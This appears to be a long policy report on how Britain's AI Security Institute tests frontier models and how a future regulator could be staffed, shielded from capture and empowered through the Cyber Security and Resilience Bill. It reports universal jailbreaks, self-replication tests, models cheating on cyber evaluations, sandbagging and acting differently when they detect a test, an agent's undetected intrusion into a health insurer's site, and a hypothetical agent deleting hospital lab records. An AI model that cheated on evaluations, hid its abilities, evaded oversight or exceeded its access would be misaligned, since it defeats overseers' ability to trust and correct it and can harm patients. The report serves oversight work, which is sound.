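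The Institute also tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers without permission. It breaks this into simplified tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. The best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5% across 11 tasks, while two models exceeded 60% in the summer of 2025. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The Institute judged them unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

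A developer can limit any of these tests through the access it grants. Because the Institute works through the developer's servers, the developer can also cap how much testers run or end their access partway through testing.

### Safeguards

Testers check safeguards by attacking them. A jailbreak makes a model answer requests that its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. By December 2025 the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

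The Institute compared the defences against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's and more than seven hours to get past the second's. Protection against other kinds of misuse was often weaker. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are especially hard to protect because users can easily remove the safeguards. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

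The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into building and testing them, and more capable models did not reliably have stronger ones. This makes safeguards a more promising subject for regulation than ability, because a company can improve them by spending more. At present, a company can exclude a category of misuse from the Institute's tests or withhold details of how its safeguards work.

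### Private reports and published results

The Institute reports weaknesses to the developer in private, so the company can fix them before attackers find out. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote in September 2025 that they had fixed weaknesses found by the Institute. The private reports are probably the most useful product of the voluntary system, and they depend on technical staff on both sides talking frankly.

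A developer may choose not to fix a weakness the Institute finds, or may release the model before finishing the fix. It can also decline to tell the Institute what it did. Outsiders usually learn of a fix only when the company or the Institute announces it, so they cannot tell how many warnings led to no change.

The Institute has published more detail over time. Its *Trends Report* drew on research on more than 30 systems but named no models or companies in its results, and it withheld details of the most dangerous tasks. Readers could see the general trend but not which developer had weak safeguards. The Institute's 2026 cyber evaluations name the models and give the number of attempts. No Act requires the Institute to publish anything, and its need for access to future models gives it a reason to be tactful about current ones.

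### The record of voluntary access

At Sunak's summit in November 2023, governments and leading companies agreed that testing was important. By February 2024 the Institute had begun testing models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the Institute access to their forthcoming models and that Anthropic had released its latest models without pre-release testing by the Institute. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such testing. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

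The following month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess the risks of their models before release and to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. If they could not keep a model below that level, they would not develop or release it. They also promised to publish their plans for doing this.

In the Seoul commitments, the companies were much vaguer about outside testers. They said they would consider external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments, and explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the home government is that of the United States. The commitments therefore gave the Institute no clear right to test American models, and they carried no penalty for companies that broke them.

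Access improved even though the law did not change, and two of the companies in Politico's report, Anthropic and OpenAI, became regular partners. In November 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly published a pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. A year later the Institute reported on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and in 2026 it tested Mythos Preview before release.

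The arrangement failed in September 2026. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the Institute, although American testers had access. Kelly described this as the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of pre-release testing, which is hard to reconcile with the reports from 2024.

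Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the generally available Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Institute could therefore learn only part of what it wanted to know by testing the public version. Anthropic did use an outside evaluator, the American non-profit METR, whose findings supported Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research.

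Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Institute reportedly would not get to test them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

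The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That was short, but long enough to miss a launch. Mythos 5.1 had come out more than three weeks before the request became public. By December the Institute was again publishing tests of OpenAI models with their safeguards off.

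The refusals of 2024 seem to have come from commercial reluctance, which the companies overcame. In September 2026 the obstacle was a foreign government, which the Institute could not win over by being a good partner to developers. British officials share Reynolds's worry about losing access if Britain regulates (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*), but the Institute had already lost access once when there was no regulator.

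### What a test result can prove

If a model takes over a simulated network in all 12 attempts, it can do so under those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence that a model can't, as DSIT warned in 2023, and how weak depends on the effort put into the test.

Test results depend heavily on how much computing a model can use. In the ranges, the Institute let models process up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. For its long-term trend, the Institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones. Its February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, close to the figure Narayan gave Parliament, used that cap. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the Institute cannot calculate a figure.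 It has since shown that raising such caps changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move.

Successful results also need careful interpretation. The first two ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. Zero Energy was harder, but it also had no security team watching, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In July 2026 the Institute announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure, so staff have to read records of what the model did as well as check its score.

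Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Institute calls a model's deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Some models can sandbag when told to, in ways that are hard to spot. For its *Trends Report*, the Institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming without being told to. The search would have missed a model that didn't write such reasoning down. In a few cases, models did notice the test and act differently.

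That evidence is now a year old, and the concern has grown. In April 2026 the Institute reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a staff member's identity. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. After the supply-chain incident, Anthropic and the Institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. These have very different implications for safety, and the test scores alone are not enough to show which is right.

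As an adviser, the Institute can publish an uncertain result and state its doubts, as it did for Mythos Preview, and leave others to decide how much weight to give it. A regulator has to decide by a set date whether a company may go ahead, and may have to defend that decision in court.

If the law let a company release any model in which testers had found no serious danger, the company would benefit from a short test, a small computing budget and a version that refused most requests. To prevent this, the law would have to guarantee testers enough time and access, or require the developer to show that its model was safe. It would also have to cover later checkpoints, since a company could otherwise submit one version and release a stronger one.

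If a regulator blocked a release because of a test, the developer's lawyers would look for mistakes in the test. A setup error like the one in Zero Energy, which the Institute can disclose and correct in a research paper, might be enough to overturn the decision. The regulator would need to document its methods, repeat important tests and let the company challenge the findings. The Institute's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that a newer version of the model could arrive before that process was over.

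## Where a regulator's technical knowledge would come from

To block a model and defend the decision in court, a regulator would need people who could design a test, run it and explain the result to a judge. Such people are scarce, and many work for the companies that build frontier models. Those companies also hold the computing power and the unreleased models, and treat much of what they know about training as a trade secret. Officials who want to write technical rules therefore have to learn from the developers, or from the few outsiders to whom developers have given access.

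Officials' technical knowledge soon goes out of date. If ministers had written one of the Institute's 2025 cyber tests into law as the way to identify dangerous models, the test might no longer distinguish one leading model from another. Someone who follows the research has to keep revising such rules.

Outsiders can study open-weight models without asking permission, which helps a little. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A university lab can therefore learn a good deal about what frontier models could do about six months ago, but a regulator would have to make decisions about models that had not yet been released.

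In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the problem to the early factory laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as new laws. The comparison is fair, although an AI inspector needs the company's help to examine its models, whereas a factory inspector could walk into a mill and see a child at a machine.

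The sector regulators are in a weaker position than the Institute. The government gave them £10 million to build AI skills. An equal split among the 14 regulators whom ministers had asked for AI plans would have given each about £714,000, enough to pay four of the Institute's best-paid researchers for a year. In 2024 a House of Commons committee calculated that this share was about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

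### Staff hired from the laboratories

Apollo's plan depended on the state having its own experts, and the Institute now has many. DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff there in its annual report, published shortly before the department was abolished.

The AI Security Institute pays researchers and engineers well by public-sector standards. Its *Expression of Interest*, an open job advertisement, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. The posts are outside the usual pay framework for the government's digital staff. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", which is between two-fifths and half of the total. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base alone.

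The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in its AI security research unit in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. Developers pay more than either the Turing or the AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute cannot easily match them, partly because its senior researchers already earn about as much as its managers. It advertised its most senior post, Director AISI, at £100,000 to £162,500 in 2026.

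Hiring speed was another obstacle. The law normally requires the civil service to recruit through fair and open competition, which is slow, while AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, describes its solution in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 it began a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let the Institute appoint a small number of people without open competition, provided that the jobs were of an agreed type and the candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, raised the limit on appointments and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It publishes the more senior appointments.

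The drawback is that these jobs are temporary. Ministers can bring in specialists without competition for up to two years to meet an urgent need, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the Institute's head of testing as one such appointee, approved for 24 months from April 2025. Hiring on this basis is reasonable for a new research team but poorly suited to a regulator, whose cases might last longer than the contracts of the people who ran the tests. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* also suggests that the need is permanent, since it gives AI as a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

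Losing one person can matter a great deal in a group this small. Leung, now the Institute's vice-chair, helped set it up and build its research programme. At the end of September 2026 she gave up her full-time posts at the Institute and as the Prime Minister's AI adviser for personal reasons, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office said a new adviser would follow "in due course".

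Money is a smaller constraint than pay rules. The Treasury allocated £240 million to the Institute in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was part of £2 billion for AI, which Highways Magazine reports covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly, the Institute's share is £60 million a year.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October ahead of the Budget, confirms "an additional £120 million investment" for testing, research and the development of technical standards. It does not give the years in which the Institute will receive the money. If they are the same four years as the earlier funding, the total rises to £90 million a year.

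A hundred researchers on the top salary would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions. The Institute also pays for computing, grants and other staff, but it could probably afford higher salaries if the rules allowed them. Some regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, are outside the civil service and set their own pay.

### Borrowed expertise

An advisory board is the cheapest way to get outside knowledge. The 2023 Taskforce's board gave it quick access to people it could not have hired, including Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI. But board members have other jobs, so while they can say whether a research programme looks sensible and make introductions, they will not spend three weeks finding out why a model failed a test.

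Secondments, in which an organisation lends a member of staff, provide more working time. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined the Frontier AI Taskforce on secondment to design tests of models' social effects. Yarin Gal became the Taskforce's research director while remaining a professor at Oxford. Secondees bring current knowledge, but the regulator would lose it when they left. A developer that lent staff would also have an interest in the regulator's decisions, so the regulator would have to keep those secondees away from the developer's models and probably from its competitors' too.

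Contracts let a public body buy a particular skill. In 2023 the Taskforce worked with Trail of Bits, a security firm, on cyber risks, and with ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, on risks just beyond the frontier. ARC Evals was valuable because it had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. But there are few such evaluators, and three years later Anthropic used the same organisation to assess Mythos 5.1 when the Institute had no access. A regulator that relied on contractors would often hire people who also worked with the developer, and it would still need staff who could judge whether the contractor had done the job well.

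Grants reach a wider range of researchers, and AISI describes more than £15 million in grant funding alongside its in-house work. They suit open questions, such as how to detect a model that deliberately underperforms. They are less useful for a decision due next month, because academics choose their own methods and pace and usually cannot see unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the Institute should not become a research funder, since this could overstretch its technical staff. It already funds research on a modest scale, but their concern is sound, because the people best able to judge proposals also run the tests.

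Standards bodies write agreed technical documents that a law can refer to instead of setting out every detail. Their committees bring together companies, academics, officials and sometimes consumer groups, so the resulting standard has wide support and other countries may adopt it. Writing one usually takes years, though, and large companies can afford to send more people to more meetings than a charity can. Narayan said in October that the Institute would take "a significant role" in shaping the common understanding of technical standards, and that it would publish its first view of where progress was needed that same afternoon. Publishing its own view is quicker than waiting for a formal committee, but a document from one country's research institute has less authority abroad than a formal standard.

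The remaining source is the developers, who alone know how they trained a model, what their internal tests found and how their staff use it before release. They also choose what to share. In September 2023 the Taskforce wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had "already committed to giving us deep model access". By the following April, Politico reported, pre-release testing was barely happening. A legal right to documents would help, but a regulator would still need enough knowledge of its own to notice what was missing from them.

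### How developers could capture a regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It can happen without bribery, because officials who spend their days with a company's engineers may come to share the engineers' view of which risks are serious and which rules are practical. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture as companies raced to dominate the market for large language models, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee feared that a few firms could consolidate control, and it wanted the government to put more weight on competition and transparency.

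Staff moving between developers and the regulator is the most familiar way for developers to gain influence over it. A researcher on a two-year government contract has to think about the next job, and developers are the most likely employers. Even an honest researcher may hesitate to write a report that would delay a future employer's launch. Hiring from developers has a subtler effect. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may also have absorbed their old company's assumptions about which problems matter.

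A regulator could also get technical knowledge from evaluators. But if a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, it can choose a more agreeable one next time. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Refusing fees only partly protects an AI evaluator, because the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

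Dependence on industry for methods and equipment is the hardest kind to avoid. Under the Seoul commitments, each company defines for itself the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. A regulator without its own view might simply adopt those definitions, and developers would then have written their own rules. Accepting equipment from companies also creates obligations. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new government AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models, while the government is spending £100 million on the lab. The lab will not regulate anybody, and the credits may do a great deal of good, but a government that relies on two companies for its defences against disease has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

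Nothing in the public record shows that developers have captured the Institute. It broke the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, and it has published unflattering results about named models. But it has no power to block a release, so developers have had little reason to try to capture it. They would have much more to gain from influencing a regulator that could delay a release.

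### Remedies and their costs

Regulators usually deal with staff leaving for industry by imposing a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for companies they oversaw. The Taskforce's appointments were subject to the civil service's business appointment rules, which let the government make departing staff wait before taking certain jobs. A strict version would damage recruitment, because someone who joined for two years and then had to spend a year away from the leading developers would give up three years of an unusually lucrative career. The government could pay people during the wait. It could also apply the long wait only to staff who decide cases and give researchers a shorter one.

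Conflict-of-interest rules can keep people who arrive from industry off cases that involve a former employer. This works well where there are hundreds of firms, but there are only a few frontier developers. A regulator that excluded every former OpenAI researcher from OpenAI's cases might have nobody left who understood the model.

A levy would make developers pay for oversight without letting them choose who does it. Financial firms already fund the Financial Conduct Authority through compulsory fees. A levy set by law would break the link between a payment and a particular result, and it would spare the regulator an annual argument with the Treasury. A levy of £90 million a year would be small for the largest AI companies, but very few companies would be paying it. If one of four developers withdrew from Britain, the regulator might lose a quarter of its income, and its managers would know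 this when they considered a penalty. The Treasury could remove most of that pressure by guaranteeing the budget and keeping the levy for itself.

The regulator could also choose each developer's tester from an approved list, with developers paying into a common fund. To get onto the list, a tester would need accreditation, a formal finding that it is competent to do a certain kind of test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which already accredits laboratories and inspection firms, could accredit AI testers once the Institute had helped to set the requirements.

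This is the best available answer to evaluators' conflicts of interest, but it depends on agreement about what a competent test looks like, and the science is not settled enough for that in every area. An accreditor can check today whether a firm keeps good records, protects secrets and runs a known cyber test correctly. It would struggle to judge whether a firm can detect a model that is hiding its abilities. Fixed criteria might also favour established firms and discourage new methods. With so few qualified evaluators, the regulator might have little choice about whom to assign.

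If a regulator publishes its methods, outside experts can find mistakes, and the regulator will find it harder to favour one company quietly. The Institute's testing software, Inspect, is already free for anyone to use and examine, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. But if the regulator published everything, a developer could train a model to do well on a known test, and detailed tasks about weapons could help people who want to cause harm. The regulator could instead publish its methods and scoring rules but keep the questions secret. Outsiders would then have to trust it on the questions, unless a few of them with security clearance could check.

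Advisers from civil society and affected fields can notice harms that AI researchers overlook. The 2023 advisory board included Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, to advise on AI in medicine. But one doctor on a board of AI scientists and security officials can do little to change its direction. Charities and professional bodies also have less money and time than developers, so a regulator that wanted serious advice from them would have to pay for it and explain the technical material. Some evidence would be secret, and they still could not see it.

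Parliament can help from outside if the testing body cooperates. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the Institute had taken too long to arrange a meeting and had then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. The committee wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". A busy research team may have had an innocent reason, but a regulator would need to treat requests from MPs as part of its job.

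These remedies conflict with each other. Long cooling-off periods make hiring harder, which increases reliance on contractors, who are more likely to have developers as clients. If Britain could adopt only a few, the best to start with would be independent funding and control over the choice of evaluator, because they remove a developer's direct influence over its testers without reducing the number of people willing to do the work.

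### Verification and the assurance industry

Ministers want private companies to do more of the checking. AI assurance services assess whether an AI system works as its maker says. Verification is a newer and narrower field, which the Cabinet Office describes as checking that claims about how developers built, tested and assessed a system stand up to scrutiny. For example, if an evaluation showed that a model could not take over a network, verification could show that the company released that same model and not a stronger version. It could also show that a training run used no more computing power than the company declared.

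A regulator would need both. A test result gives little information about a model that has since changed, as the later version of Mythos Preview showed. Verification could also reduce how much a regulator has to take on trust from a developer, or one government from another. The government said in October 2026 that some of the field's leading organisations were in Britain, and it promised more details of its support "in the coming months". Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to develop a research programme with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on verification or on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

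The plans for the wider assurance industry are further along. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the industry already supports about 12,500 jobs in Britain and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. In its 2025 roadmap for the industry, the government aimed to raise professional standards and estimated that the market could grow to nearly £20 billion a year with the right support. The roadmap included an £11 million fund for new assurance technology.

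Those figures are a poor guide to how many firms could test a frontier model. A company that checks a bank's loan software for bias provides AI assurance, but it may have no one who can assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The roadmap's fund is also less than a tenth of the Institute's new £120 million. Testing for the most dangerous abilities requires secret knowledge and access to unreleased models, so a regulator would still depend on the Institute and a handful of specialists to do it.

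Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the Institute help the industry grow. Inspect could become the standard tool, which would lower new firms' costs and let them hire staff already trained on it. The government could also create demand through its own purchasing, for example by requiring approved British testers for AI in critical infrastructure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would take the Institute beyond its role as a security research body and would need a political decision.

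Shared tools would make results easier to compare but would also spread the same mistakes. If the Institute wrote an independent evaluator's software, set its criteria and trained its staff, the evaluator would probably miss whatever the Institute had missed. A regulator should therefore allow testers who use different methods, and occasionally give the same model to two of them.

The government's hopes for economic growth create another difficulty, because assessors make money by selling assessments and developers prefer assessors who are quick and approving. In the same 2024 report, the Lords committee called for "accredited standards and common auditing methods" as an immediate priority, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. Without such standards and methods, customers can't easily tell a demanding assessor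 from a lenient one, and the lenient one will often be cheaper.

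## The legal powers ministers have promised, dropped and sought

A regulator needs a law before it can make a developer hand over a model. Labour promised one in its 2024 manifesto but had not introduced it by December 2026. Instead, in October 2026, ministers tabled an amendment on AI to a cyber security bill already going through Parliament. The amendment could give the state power over some AI companies, but it is based on the security of services such as hospitals and power stations and does not deal with the decision to release a model.

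### The frontier AI bill

In February 2024, when Labour was in opposition, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace voluntary testing with a statutory code. Developers would have to tell the government when they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability. They would also have to test it under independent oversight and share the results. In its manifesto that June, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

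The new government was more tentative. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the coming session of Parliament, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills included one on cyber security but none on AI.

Kyle was clearer at a Financial Times conference that November, when he said legislation in 2025 would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body.

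The Seoul commitments were too vague about outside evaluation to oblige anyone to hand over a model, even if an Act enforced them. To make the agreements binding, Parliament would have had to write a new duty setting out which models it covered, what access testers would get and how long before release they would get it. Giving the Institute a statutory footing would have been simpler.

Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it until the summer to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. The original bill was short and dealt mainly with large language models, which it would have required companies to give the Institute for testing. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that also covered copyright.

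Adding copyright made the bill much harder to pass. A testing duty would have affected a few companies, several of which already worked with the Institute. Copyright set the AI industry against musicians, authors and newspapers, and peers had spent that spring fighting the government over it in a different bill. There was a case for settling both questions together, but doing so meant a fairly simple safety measure had to wait until one of the most contested issues in technology policy was resolved.

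The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, confirmed that the cyber security bill would carry over into the new session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Government bills that have not finished their passage by the end of a session are normally dropped. But work on compulsory pre-release testing lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as Prime Minister, the Guardian reported on 18 September.

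Andy Burnham's government has not settled the matter. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described it as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan promised that month to "legislate wherever necessary", but by December Reynolds was rejecting compulsory testing.

In a warning to MPs at the end of November, Burnham confirmed that a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had probably involved AI tools, and he proposed a rapid review of every department's defences. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reported that he also set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and getting the most benefit from AI while reducing its risks. He still did not commit to a law, and Khan objected that "principles are not laws".

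### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already covered

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. It updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which ADS describes as Britain's only cross-sector cyber security rules. The regulations cover organisations that provide essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some online services. These organisations must protect their computer systems and report serious incidents to a regulator. Each sector has its own regulator, which for hospitals in England is the health secretary.

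The Bill extends the rules to more organisations. It classes data centres above a certain size as essential services, along with companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances. It also covers large and medium-sized managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT for them. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that these firms' "deep access into their customers' systems" makes them an increasingly attractive way in for attackers.

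Regulators could also designate a critical supplier, a company whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. In the version the government introduced, the company had to supply the service's operator directly, and the disruption had to be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life. A regulator could not designate a company merely because its product was dangerous.

Companies based abroad would not be exempt from the rules. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) applies the rules on essential services to an operator "whether or not the person is established in the United Kingdom". Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the test for the newly covered companies is whether they provide the relevant service in Britain.

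Regulators would also get stronger powers. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list clauses on demanding information, fining companies, enforcing decisions and hearing appeals. Another clause lets regulators charge the organisations they oversee, similar to the levy an AI regulator might use. A regulated organisation would have to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours of learning about it and send a full report within 72 hours.

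ADS gives the maximum fine for a critical supplier as £17 million, but for the most serious breaches the Bill as introduced sets the limit at £17 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An AI developer with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore face a fine of £400 million.

Part 4 of the Bill, the closest it comes to a stop power, lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations when a threat to their systems puts national security at risk. A minister might use it to make an electricity company disconnect some software, but the direction would bind only that company. The software's developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

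None of this was written with frontier models in mind. The Bill would require a British data centre that hosts a model to look after its power, cooling and networks, but would not make it responsible for what the model did for a customer. A model could help someone plan a biological attack without any failure in the data centre's security.

### Attempts to add AI to the Bill

PauseAI UK, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, sent evidence to the Commons committee that examined the Bill in February 2026. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a backbench amendment proposed before MPs returned to the Bill in June, would give the Secretary of State "last-resort" powers in an AI emergency. It would also require reports on the possible causes of such emergencies, including attacks by hostile states,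 autonomous hacking, and systems that could "escape human oversight".

That amendment went further than anything the government had offered because it dealt with an AI system as the source of an emergency, while the rest of the Bill deals mainly with the victim's defences. But an order from a British minister under a power of last resort may come too late if a model has already copied itself to computers abroad or people have downloaded its parameters.

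In August, Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that ministers were considering new measures for the Bill, including a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. In early September, Howse (2026) wrote in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

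A purchasing ban might persuade a developer to cooperate if hospitals, banks and power companies were an important market for it. A restriction on access could keep a model from ordinary users as well. That would be much closer to what people usually mean by regulating a frontier model, and a much bigger step for a government worried about losing access to American technology.

On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government was exploring changes to the Bill to deal with loss of control and serious AI incidents. Narayan added the same day that the changes would include "ensuring serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed". Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, noted that many details were still undecided. A week later the government tabled its amendment.

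### The October amendment

Ministers presented the amendment as a way to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations would follow, along with consultation with industry.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the columnist Elle Smith (2026) described much broader powers, under which officials could inspect AI companies and test their systems largely as they saw fit. They could also order developers to run tests themselves. Companies that refused could face sanctions, and the powers could apply to developers anywhere in the world.

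Smith thought an AI developer could be covered as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model, even an open-weight one. Open-weight models are harder to fit into the Bill as introduced, because an operator that downloads a free model may never have dealt with its developer, so it is doubtful that the developer has supplied the operator directly.

Investigating an incident is also very different from inspecting a company at any time. Britain's air accident investigators can demand evidence after a crash, and their reports have made flying safer, but they do not decide whether an aircraft may enter service. The AI powers would resemble theirs if they began only after an incident, but if officials could use them whenever a model supported an essential service, they could look for faults before anything went wrong. The government's stated purpose suggests powers that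 begin only after an incident, while Smith's reading suggests the broader version.

The Bill's existing structure suggests that the sector regulators would do much of the work, but few of them have anyone who can test a frontier model. The 2018 rules allow a regulator to appoint someone else to carry out an inspection for it. A health regulator could in principle appoint the Institute's researchers, who would then be working under a legal power that the Institute itself does not have. Developers might speak to the researchers less freely afterwards.

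Much of the scheme would depend on secondary legislation. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a cyber security company, told Muncaster that the success of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and what counted as an incident. If ministers define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, they may miss a smaller model that someone has turned into a capable hacking agent. Regulators will also get more reports than they can read if every unexpected action by an agent counts as an incident.

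A reporting duty also depends on someone noticing the incident. Baker pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, went undetected for months. A 24-hour deadline that starts when an operator learns of a problem would have made no difference during that time. Baker therefore wanted operators to monitor agents while they run. Monitoring may cost operators more than reporting, but without it the government would learn mainly about obvious failures.

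The government also planned to limit which countries could receive information under the Bill. Telecompaper lists the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The limit could reassure a developer that has to describe an unfixed weakness in its model, and it would still let British officials share what they learned with the American agencies that test the same models.

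### An AI agent in a hospital laboratory

Hospitals depend heavily on outside companies. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. An AI agent could cause similar disruption without any criminal involvement.

Suppose a laboratory company tests blood for an NHS hospital. It buys an AI agent from a small British software firm to manage its database, and the agent runs on an American developer's model. While trying to clear a backlog, the agent deletes the links between samples and patients. The laboratory cannot match results to patients, so the hospital cancels operations.

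The hospital is already under the NIS Regulations, which cover accidental failures as well as attacks, so it would have to report the disruption. The regulator could ask what had happened, how the hospital had checked its supplier and why it had no adequate backup.

If a regulator had designated the laboratory as a critical supplier, officials could demand its records and inspect its systems. They could find out what permissions it had given the agent and whether a person had to approve large changes. They could also order improvements and fine the laboratory if it did not make them.

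The software firm is harder to regulate under the Bill. It manages part of another company's IT, so it might count as a managed service provider, but the Bill covers only large and medium-sized ones. It would probably not be a critical supplier either under the Bill as introduced, because it sells to the laboratory and has no contract with the hospital. Many companies that sell AI agents are small and sell to businesses that are themselves suppliers, so many could fall outside the Bill in the same way.

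Without the October amendment, British officials could ask the American developer for help but would have little basis for demanding it. If Smith is right about the amendment, it would let them inspect the developer, test the model and make the developer run its own tests. They might want to know which version of the model the agent had used, whether earlier tests had shown similar behaviour, and whether the model deleted the links again when testers recreated the task.

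| Organisation | What officials could demand | What they still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | An incident report, records, and better checks on its suppliers | Make it responsible for how the developer trained the model |
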